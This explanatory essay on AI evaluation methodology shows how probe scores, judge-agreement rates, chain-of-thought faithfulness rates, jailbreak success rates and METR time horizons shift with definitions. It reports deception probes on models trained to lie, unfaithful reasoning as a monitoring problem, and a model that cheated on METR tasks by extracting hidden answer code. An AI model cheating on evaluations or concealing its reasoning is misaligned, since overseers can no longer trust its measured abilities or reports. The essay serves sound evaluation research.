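A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth thus has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu obtained 0.006, averaged over three training runs, from a version of Gemma 2 9B that he had rewarded for deceiving rivals. The true bit could still be read from the same activations, since probes he trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000. The score of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The probes that scored 1.000 had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

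To compare conditions, he gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. He trained one probe on ally conversations under a reference instruction and froze it, then trained a new probe for each of the other fourteen instructions. The new probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, and no wording produced an inversion.

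The largest gap was under one instruction, where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations. Both had classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, so the usual validation did not reveal the problem. The new probes' AUROCs also differed by a median of 0.335 between pairs of instructions under which the model deceived rivals about equally often, compared with 0.025 for the frozen probe.

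Jayabahu therefore advises researchers to score all conditions with one frozen direction, and to report those scores beside the refitted probes' scores, before interpreting a difference as a change in the model. The 70.6% that Natarajan and colleagues attribute to the training prompts supports this advice by showing how much a score can move when only the probe changes.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took directions trained on the original game and applied them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. For one model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. The frozen result alone would have suggested that the truth was missing from the activations. When the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still present, but the old direction no longer detects it, so a monitor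 that relies on that direction has stopped working. Jayabahu tested this on a game with one-token answers, and nobody knows yet how well the advice carries over to long responses, where averaging and thresholds can also change the results.

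## Agreement with human preferences: one table, several rates

A probe score depends on many settings that readers never see. Measuring agreement with human preferences is simpler, since it only requires counting how often two raters chose the same answer, but the result still depends on what researchers count as agreement. Human voters are slow and expensive, so researchers who want to know which of two chatbots people prefer often have a judge model pick the better answer. They justify this with an agreement rate, such as "the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time". Different definitions of agreement can produce rates 20 percentage points apart from the same votes.

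### A hundred pairs of answers

In this invented example, a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each marks every pair as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie".

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 34 | 6 | 5 | 45 |
| Human: B | 6 | 24 | 5 | 35 |
| Human: tie | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 37 | 15 | 100 |

The raters give the same verdict on 34 + 24 + 5 = 63 pairs, so exact agreement is 63%. That may seem too strict a measure of the judge, since the raters pick opposite winners on only 12 pairs. On the remaining 25, one says "tie" and the other picks a winner, which is a milder disagreement. Half credit for those 25 pairs raises the rate to 75.5%.

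An evaluator may also leave out ties on the grounds that they don't show which response is better. Dropping only the pairs that the person called a tie leaves 80 pairs with 58 matches, or 72.5%. Dropping every pair that either rater called a tie leaves 70 pairs, still with 58 matches, or 83%.

All these rates include some agreement by chance, which Cohen's kappa subtracts. The row and column totals give a chance agreement of 0.45 × 0.48 + 0.35 × 0.37 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.3755, and kappa is 0.41. On the 70 pairs without ties, chance agreement is 0.51 and kappa is 0.65.

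| Rule | Pairs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 100 | 63% |
| Half credit when only one rater says "tie" | 100 | 75.5% |
| Drop the person's ties | 80 | 72.5% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 70 | 83% |
| Kappa with ties | 100 | 0.41 |
| Kappa without ties | 70 | 0.65 |

The 83% is a reasonable figure to use if the judge only needs to pick the better answer when there is a clear winner. It is misleading if the judge is supposed to stand in for people who often see no difference between two answers. This judge recognised only 5 of the person's 20 ties, and the 83% doesn't reflect that failure.

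### MT-Bench and its two set-ups

The 85% figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 and other models could replace human voters. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes.

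Zheng and colleagues first had to deal with answer order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. In a hard test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so 23.8% of the time. The researchers therefore asked each judge twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie.

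The judge's ties then include both pairs it found equally good and pairs on which it contradicted itself. Suppose 10 of the judge's 15 ties in the invented table were flips, and the person preferred A in four of those pairs, preferred B in four and called two ties. Counting flips as ties gives the 63% from before. Leaving those 10 pairs out gives 61 matches in 90, or 68%. If the evaluator had asked the judge only once per pair, with A and B in random order, each flip would have come out as A or B by chance, and the expected rate would be 65%.

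Zheng and colleagues report agreement under two set-ups. One includes all votes, with flips as ties, and random guessing would score 33%. The other includes only votes for a winner, and guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the first question in each conversation, with the number of votes in brackets:

| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | All votes | Without ties and flips |
|---|---|---|
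| GPT-4, comparing two answers | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4, grading each answer separately | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
| Claude-v1, comparing two answers | 54% (1,341) | 85% (648) |
| Another person | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |

Three judges that differ by up to 12 points in the first column are indistinguishable in the second, because dropping ties removes the comparisons on which a weaker judge was undecided or inconsistent. Claude-v1's 85% is based on fewer than half of its votes, while GPT-4's figure is based on 64% of its votes. The gap also narrowed on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Dropping ties there raised agreement with users from 64% to 87% for GPT-4 and from 53% to 84% for Claude. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 picks a winner more often and that the other judges also do well when they pick one. But their abstract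 gives only the higher kind of figure, "over 80% agreement", so someone who reads only the abstract will think that the judge and the person differ on fewer than one pair in five.

The number of ties also depends on how the researchers collected and grouped the votes. On the MT-Bench voting screen, they asked people to use the tie button sparingly. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own small judge on Chatbot Arena votes, they merged "tie" with the separate option for two bad answers, so a voter who finds both answers excellent and one who finds both useless count as agreeing.

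The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. With ties left out, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models included LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant and usually lost. Adding more models like it would raise the agreement rate even with the same judge.

### One person or the majority

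GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% at which people agreed with each other, and Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 follows the majority closely. They explain in their appendix why the comparison favours the judge. Suppose that three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among people is one third. A judge that sides with the majority and votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

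If the evaluator uses the majority vote as the reference, the same judge scores 100% on this question. Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement with the majority for MT-Bench, but GPT-4's results hardly changed, at 67% with ties and 85% without. This may be because the "majority" was a single person for many pairs, as the published vote counts suggest an average of only about 1.6 human votes per pair.

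They propose that it is better to compare GPT-4's agreement with individuals to how often those individuals agree with the majority, since no judge can do better than always voting with the majority. This sets a ceiling of 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 is 15 points below the ceiling with ties but only 5 points below it without them, so the claim that it matches human agreement is much easier to defend when ties are excluded. The real ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because a person who was the only voter on a pair automatically agrees with the majority.

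The reference votes were not very firm either. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may have persuaded them on a matter of taste.

### Twenty-one judges and three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, which compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judge models from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes, JudgeBench supplied 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. They switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the results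 may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

"Exact match" in this study is the share of matching verdicts among pairs that the human reference doesn't call a tie. For every judge on every benchmark, it was higher than kappa:

| Benchmark | Mean exact match | Mean gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 23.7 points |
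| RewardBench | 91% | 10.2 points |

(The paper's text gives 10.4 for RewardBench, but the figures for the individual judges average 10.2.) On MT-Bench, even the best judge by kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% exact match and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

Rearranging the definition of kappa shows what the gap consists of when both statistics come from the same table:

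$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is the share of disagreements, $1 - p_o$, multiplied by $p_e/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_e$ is chance agreement and depends on the mix of labels. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1. With three equally common labels, $p_e$ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 0.5. With two labels split 90 to 10, $p_e$ is 0.82 and the multiplier is about 4.6, so a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs has a gap of about 46 points.

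JudgeBench and RewardBench each have two labels in roughly equal numbers, so their gaps should be close to the share of disagreements, which is 21% for JudgeBench and 9% for RewardBench. The reported gaps are only slightly larger, at 23.7 and 10.2 points. JudgeBench's gap is the larger of the two mainly because judges made more mistakes on it, and the labels have little to do with the difference.

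The gap on MT-Bench needs another explanation. Norman and colleagues attribute it to balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. But for a given number of labels, chance agreement between two raters who use the labels at similar rates is lowest when the labels are balanced. They estimate chance agreement on MT-Bench at about 1/3 and write that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa near 0.48, but the formula for kappa gives 0.775 for those two numbers.

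The treatment of ties probably accounts for the rest. Exact match excludes the pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. With a chance agreement of 1/3, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of 65%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If so, including ties would account for about 20 of the 37 points between a typical judge's exact match of 85% and its kappa of 0.48, and correcting for chance would account for only 17. Norman and colleagues don't say how their kappa handles ties, but their numbers are hard to reconcile otherwise.

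Their central warning is still correct, since a reader who takes 85% at face value will overestimate these judges. But the 38.6-point inflation in MT-Bench agreement probably comes from two effects, not from chance alone.

The two studies' 85% figures also measure different things. Zheng and colleagues asked each judge about each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and left out pairs where the verdict changed. Norman and colleagues asked only once per pair for their agreement figures, so a verdict that would have changed still counts as a match or a mismatch. The effect of this difference depends on the judge. In a separate test on MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed 3.5% of verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.9% from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in that test, with a reliability of 0.992 across identical runs, because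 it favoured the same position every time.

The choice of statistic can also change which judge looks best. The seven judges with the highest exact match on MT-Bench were within one percentage point of each other. Claude Sonnet 4 was sixth by exact match but thirteenth by kappa. Changing the benchmark had a larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can agree with human preferences fairly well and still be poor at recognising which answer is correct.

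### The dispute over kappa

Norman and colleagues recommend that researchers treat kappa, or a similar coefficient, as the main result and report exact match beside it. The usual objection is that kappa depends on how common each label is, so it can change even when the judge doesn't. This happened with the hypothetical refusal counter on a different mix of prompts.

Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in their own work on RewardBench. The standard software for running judges on this benchmark always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is "A" for every pair. Chance agreement then equals the share of pairs on which the judge outputs A, which is also its raw agreement. Kappa's numerator is the difference between the two, so every judge scores 0.000, however accurate it is. After the researchers shuffled the positions, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.616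 and 0.898.

Defenders of kappa can reply that a low value on lopsided labels is often justified. In each of two more invented sets of 100 pairs, without ties, the judge agrees with the person on 90 pairs.

| | Person prefers A: judge says A / B | Person prefers B: judge says A / B | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 / 5 | 5 / 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided set | 85 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 90% | 0.44 |

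In the lopsided set, the judge picks B in only half of the pairs where the person prefers B. A judge that always picked A would also reach 90% agreement there. The raw agreement rate doesn't show this weakness, but kappa drops sharply.

But kappa doesn't show why it dropped. In the lopsided set, the judge agrees with the person on 94% of the pairs where the person prefers A and on 50% of those where the person prefers B. A judge that agrees on 72% of each kind in a balanced set has a quite different problem, but its kappa is also 0.44, and balanced accuracy is 0.72 in both cases. The difference shows only when the evaluator computes agreement separately for each kind of pair.

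It makes sense to report several statistics along with the table they come from. The table's nine counts are enough to work out every figure in this section for the first 100 pairs, including those the evaluator didn't think of. The table doesn't show how often the verdict flipped when the answers changed places, or how many people voted on each pair, so these have to be added. All of this fits in a few lines, and printing it would have shown how ties were counted in the 38.6 points.

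### When the judge gives marks

Many judges score single answers instead of choosing between two. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that researchers commonly use kappa or a related coefficient for categories and a correlation for continuous scores. Two studies that both report strong agreement with experts may therefore have measured different things.

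Correlation measures whether the judge's marks rise and fall with people's marks. It stays the same if the judge adds or subtracts a constant from every mark. A judge that deducts 12 points from every exam has a correlation of 1 with the human examiner, but if the pass mark is 50, it fails every candidate who deserved between 50 and 61 points.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this weakness. In it, 54 models acting as judges and three human experts scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1 point. A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 did. Then its kappa with the individual experts had to be about as high as the experts' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 also passed this second test. The paper explains the difference between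 the tests with a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

The number 27 depends on how close to the experts a judge has to be. Han and colleagues allowed a judge to fall up to one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa, and they calculated that standard deviation from just three pairs of experts. If they had allowed half a standard deviation, 18 judges would have passed, and 33 would have passed at 1.96.

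*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports correlation, absolute error and kappa side by side for a model that marks German law exams. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, graded 45 case solutions from 0 to 100. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing whether a person, a person using AI or a model alone had written it. Compared with the reviewers' average, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.76 and a mean absolute error of 10.8 points. Its kappa for pass-or-fail decisions, with the pass mark at 50, was 0.60.

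The judge's marks averaged only 0.01 points below the reviewers', so it was not too strict overall, which the correlation alone could not have shown. But the absolute error shows that a typical mark was about 11 points too high or too low, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Absolute error ignores direction, so a judge that was always 10.8 points too strict would have the same error and still rank every solution correctly.

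Kappa on the pass mark ignores the size of errors. A 51 from the reviewers and a 49 from the judge count as a disagreement, while a 95 from the reviewers and a 51 from the judge count as an agreement. This may be the statistic that matters most to a student, but a researcher who wants to rank models would learn more from the correlation.

An error of 10.8 points is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so the judge's errors were well within the range of human disagreement. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace one of their five blind reviewers, with some allowance for its lower cost. On solutions that people had written, with or without AI, it did well enough to replace three of the five. On the 15 solutions written by models alone,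 it could replace none, and its marks had a correlation of 0.64 with the reviewers' marks. The sample is small, so this result is tentative, but the benchmark uses the judge mainly to rank models by solutions of this kind.

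## Rates that depend on how answers are labelled

Nagl and colleagues could compare their judge's marks with those of human reviewers, but many published rates lack such a comparison. As with the invented refusal rate, a rule or a judge labels each answer, and the evaluator reports the share that received a certain label.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to monitor models by reading this reasoning, which works only if it is faithful, meaning that it discloses what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, the faithfulness rate is the share in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

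Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 such cases from 12 models and labelled all of them in three ways:

- Word patterns: 38 search patterns look for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Any match counts as an acknowledgement.
- A pipeline: a match still counts, and a panel of three language models decides the remaining cases by majority vote, on the basis of at most 4,000 characters of reasoning.
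- A single judge: Claude Sonnet 4 labels every case. It is meant to answer yes only if the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The word patterns gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. The 95% intervals for the pipeline and the judge are each less than two points wide because there are so many cases. They cover only sampling error, so a reader who saw just one of the rates would think it much more certain than it is.

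The gap between the pipeline and the judge depends heavily on the kind of hint. A sycophancy hint is somebody's opinion, such as a professor's. A consistency hint is a statement that the model chose a certain answer earlier. In the other hints, the answer appears in the question's metadata, in material about the grading, or in information the model should not have.

| Kind of hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Acknowledged by the pipeline's label only | Acknowledged by the judge's label only | Kappa |
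|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

On sycophancy hints, the two methods disagree on 885 cases, and in 883 of them only the pipeline counts an acknowledgement. They agree on 56.5% of cases, but they would agree on about 54% by chance, so kappa is close to zero.

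An example from Young shows why the two labelling methods disagree. A model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The word patterns match "professor suggested", so the case counts as faithful. The Sonnet judge labels it unfaithful because the model presents B as the result of its own analysis. The word patterns count any mention of the hint, while the judge looks for reliance on it, which Young calls "epistemic dependence".

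Young considers both readings defensible. A good argument supports the stricter one here. In every case in the dataset, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a model that claims to have reached B independently is probably wrong about how it got there. But anyone who reads its reasoning would still learn that it had seen a professor's opinion, which is enough for some kinds of monitoring. None of the three methods measures whether the model relied on the hint, because all of them use only the text. A researcher could test reliance directly by deleting the passages about the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

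Young concludes that the gap is "construct divergence" and not measurement error. That fits the sycophancy data well. But if the judge were applying a stricter version of the same rule, it would almost never find an acknowledgement that the pipeline did not, and across the other four kinds of hint it did so 720 times. In Young's example for metadata, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format", and the judge generously counted this as an implicit reference to the metadata. The panel may also have missed some acknowledgements because of the 4,000-character limit. Only human labels could show how many of these cases are errors and which classifier made them, and Young has none. He says that labelling all 10,276 cases by hand was infeasible and suggests a smaller sample for future work.

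Two labelling methods can also produce similar rates while disagreeing on many individual cases. On grader hints, the pipeline and the judge assign different labels to 543 of the 2,829 cases, or 19%. Their rates differ by only 2.9 points because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancel out. Young describes this small difference as near-agreement.

The word-pattern figures need some caution because Young's rates conflict. Weighted by number of cases, his rates for the twelve models do average about 74.4%, but his rates for the five kinds of hint average 81.9%. The pipeline counts everything that the patterns match, so its panel added more than 800 cases if 74.4% is correct, but only about 70 if 81.9% is. Young remarks that the cheapest and the most expensive method came closest to each other, 4.7 points apart, but they were 12.2 points apart if 81.9% is correct. The comparison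 between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge doesn't depend on which figure is correct.

The labelling rule also changes which model looks best. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the pipeline's labels (98.9%) and seventh by the judge's (68.3%), while AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%), so the order of these two models reverses. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a wide interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Most of the disagreement comes from these two models, and the correlation for the other ten is 0.93.

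*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion study that produced the cases, draws a conclusion that depends on the same choice. Its abstract uses the Sonnet judge's figures, in which models acknowledged consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%) least often. By the pipeline's labels, models acknowledged sycophancy hints most often.

Rates also differ between studies for reasons other than labelling. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged hints 39% of the time. His own rates were 74.8% with a Sonnet judge and 94.8% with his pipeline. He treats the three rates as measurements of different constructs. His two rates come from the same answers, so the difference between them must come from the labelling. Chen and colleagues also used a judge based on a Sonnet model, but with different prompts and a different version of DeepSeek-R1,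 and nobody has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the labelling rule.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Safety testers have the same problem with attack success rates, which measure the share of harmful requests that they got a model to fulfil. They use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack works better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful.

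One condition for comparing the two rates is called conceptual coherence, which means that it has to make sense to compare their estimands, the quantities that the rates are meant to estimate. Evaluators therefore have to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test stands for, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how several attempts at one request combine into a single result. The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must measure its own estimand accurately.

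The way attempts are combined can change a rate enormously. Suppose that each attempt at a request has a 2% chance of success. A tester who makes one attempt per request will report a rate of about 2%. Another tester makes 50 independent attempts and counts the request as a success if any of them works. In general, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

where $p$ is the chance per attempt. With $p = 0.02$ and $K = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The model is exactly as safe as before.

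Converting between a per-attempt success rate and a best-of-many rate requires knowing how the risk is spread over the requests. If each of 100 requests has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the best-of-50 rate is 64%. If two requests succeed every time and the other 98 never do, the average per attempt is still 2%, but the best-of-50 rate is also 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real example when they made a model's replies more random. Its average success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% over most of the range, while its best-of-49 rate rose.

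Chouldechova and colleagues also found a published comparison of two methods whose success rates were measured differently. One method reached 89% and the other 31% on the same model, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request, as chosen by a scoring model, whereas the 31% came from one reply per request. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies would be 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival. The first method may still be more effective, but these two rates can't establish that.

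Even when two quantities are comparable, the measurements can be invalid, for example because of the choice of prompts. Another study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts on political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A model that helps with such prompts gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

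Judge errors are the other reason. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. A judge with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR will on average report

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one model's replies, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the other's. They also cite a report of such differences in practice, in which two judges often labelled a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish a judge's error rates separately for each model and each method of attack.

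These conditions also help classify the faithfulness results. The 883 sycophancy cases look like a failure of coherence, because the two labels are answers to different questions. The metadata cases in which the judge counted a vague phrase as an acknowledgement may simply be errors, which would make them a failure of validity.

### Similar accuracy, different labels

Errors can change a rate even when everyone uses the same definition. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic evaluators that check whether a source document fully supports a claim. Unlike Young, they had human labels for every claim. The two best evaluators, GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaged 76.2% and 77.4% balanced accuracy across 14 datasets.

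Godbole and Jia then looked at which claims each evaluator flagged as unsupported. They divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. An overlap below 50% can still mean that the evaluators share most of their flagged claims. If each flags 100 claims and they have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. At an overlap of 50%, two lists of equal length share two thirds of their claims. The evaluators are clearly not interchangeable, but on most datasets they flagged some of the same claims.

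The two evaluators also made different kinds of error. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke's figures were nearly the reverse. If the reversal were exact and both evaluators checked a chatbot that gets 20% of its claims wrong, GPT-4 Turbo would flag 36% of the claims (0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.32) and Bespoke would flag 51% (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.47). The published error rates would differ by 15 points, and both would be far above the true 20%.

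Comparison with the human labels confirms that equally accurate evaluators can err in opposite directions. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and another evaluator with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when Godbole and Jia scored whole summaries. A summary counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported, so errors on single claims compound.

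Error rates also varied with the system under test, as Chouldechova and colleagues warn. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones. This may be partly because the evaluators rely on how many words a claim shares with the document. They tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the document and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its words.

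The evaluators' errors had less effect on the rankings of systems. The evaluators sometimes found a significant difference between two systems where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. But none ranked a system above one that was significantly better by the human labels. The two leading evaluators date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

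METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure of what models can do, the 50% time horizon. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR has the model attempt software tasks of many lengths, labels each run a success or a failure, and estimates the task length at which the success rate is 50%.

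Some runs don't fit either label. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in which it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR counts such runs:

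| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (METR leaves them out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten runs at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. Based on these runs alone, the estimated horizon would be shorter than 16 hours, longer than 16 hours or exactly 16 hours, respectively.

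The standard rule counts cheating as failure, so it measures the length of tasks that a model completes without cheating. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly still fails, so the figure reflects its inclination to cheat as well as its skill. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks that it may be unable to do honestly. Excluding the cheating runs assumes that the remaining runs are representative. For Sol, it also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

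Sol's ranking against other models depends on this choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. At over 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both, but METR considers values that high well outside the range its tasks can measure.

All three rules apply only to cheating that METR detects. A model that learned to hide its cheating would get a longer horizon under the standard rule without becoming more skilled. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

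METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that Sol's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art. Relying on OpenAI's scores makes this conclusion less independent than a horizon measured by METR alone would have been. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

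METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high values easier to measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run that broke the rules. Scoring the open-ended tasks again requires judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, a finding that depends on what they mean by "useful".

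### One definition or a range

Evaluators can respond by fixing one definition, publishing the exact prompt or code, and using it every time. METR's standard rule works this way, and without it the 11.3-hour figure couldn't be compared with the horizons of earlier models. A fixed definition gives the number a single stated meaning and stops anyone from choosing the most flattering rule after seeing the results.

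But readers can't tell from a single figure, such as 11.3 hours, how much it depends on the definition, and another reasonable rule gives 71 hours. The choice of rule may have mattered little when METR made it, since models that rarely cheat get similar horizons under all three rules. A precise definition can also be a bad one, like the rule Chouldechova and colleagues imagine, under which a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". And publishing the definition doesn't make the labels correct, as Godbole and Jia's evaluators show.

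Young recommends publishing the prompts and reporting a range, such as "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency". Readers can then see that the rate depends on the labelling. This is cheap to do, since the Sonnet judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each.

A range has its own drawbacks. It looks like a margin of error around one true value, but 69.7% and 82.6% count different things, and there is no reason to think that the "real" faithfulness is 76%. The ends of the range depend on which methods the evaluator tried, and a fourth method could widen it whether or not it was a careful one. For grader hints, the range is only 77.7% to 80.6%, which hides the disagreement on 19% of the cases. For Sol, "between 11 and more than 270 hours" is honest but gives a laboratory little help deciding whether to release the model.

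Ranges are especially unhelpful for comparing models. Across the pipeline and the judge, Qwen3.5-27B ranges from 68.3% to 98.9% and OLMo-3.1-32B from 71.9% to 81.0%. OLMo's rate is 12.7 points higher than Qwen's under one labelling rule and 27.0 points lower under the other. The overlapping ranges hide these differences and wrongly suggest that the two models can't be told apart.

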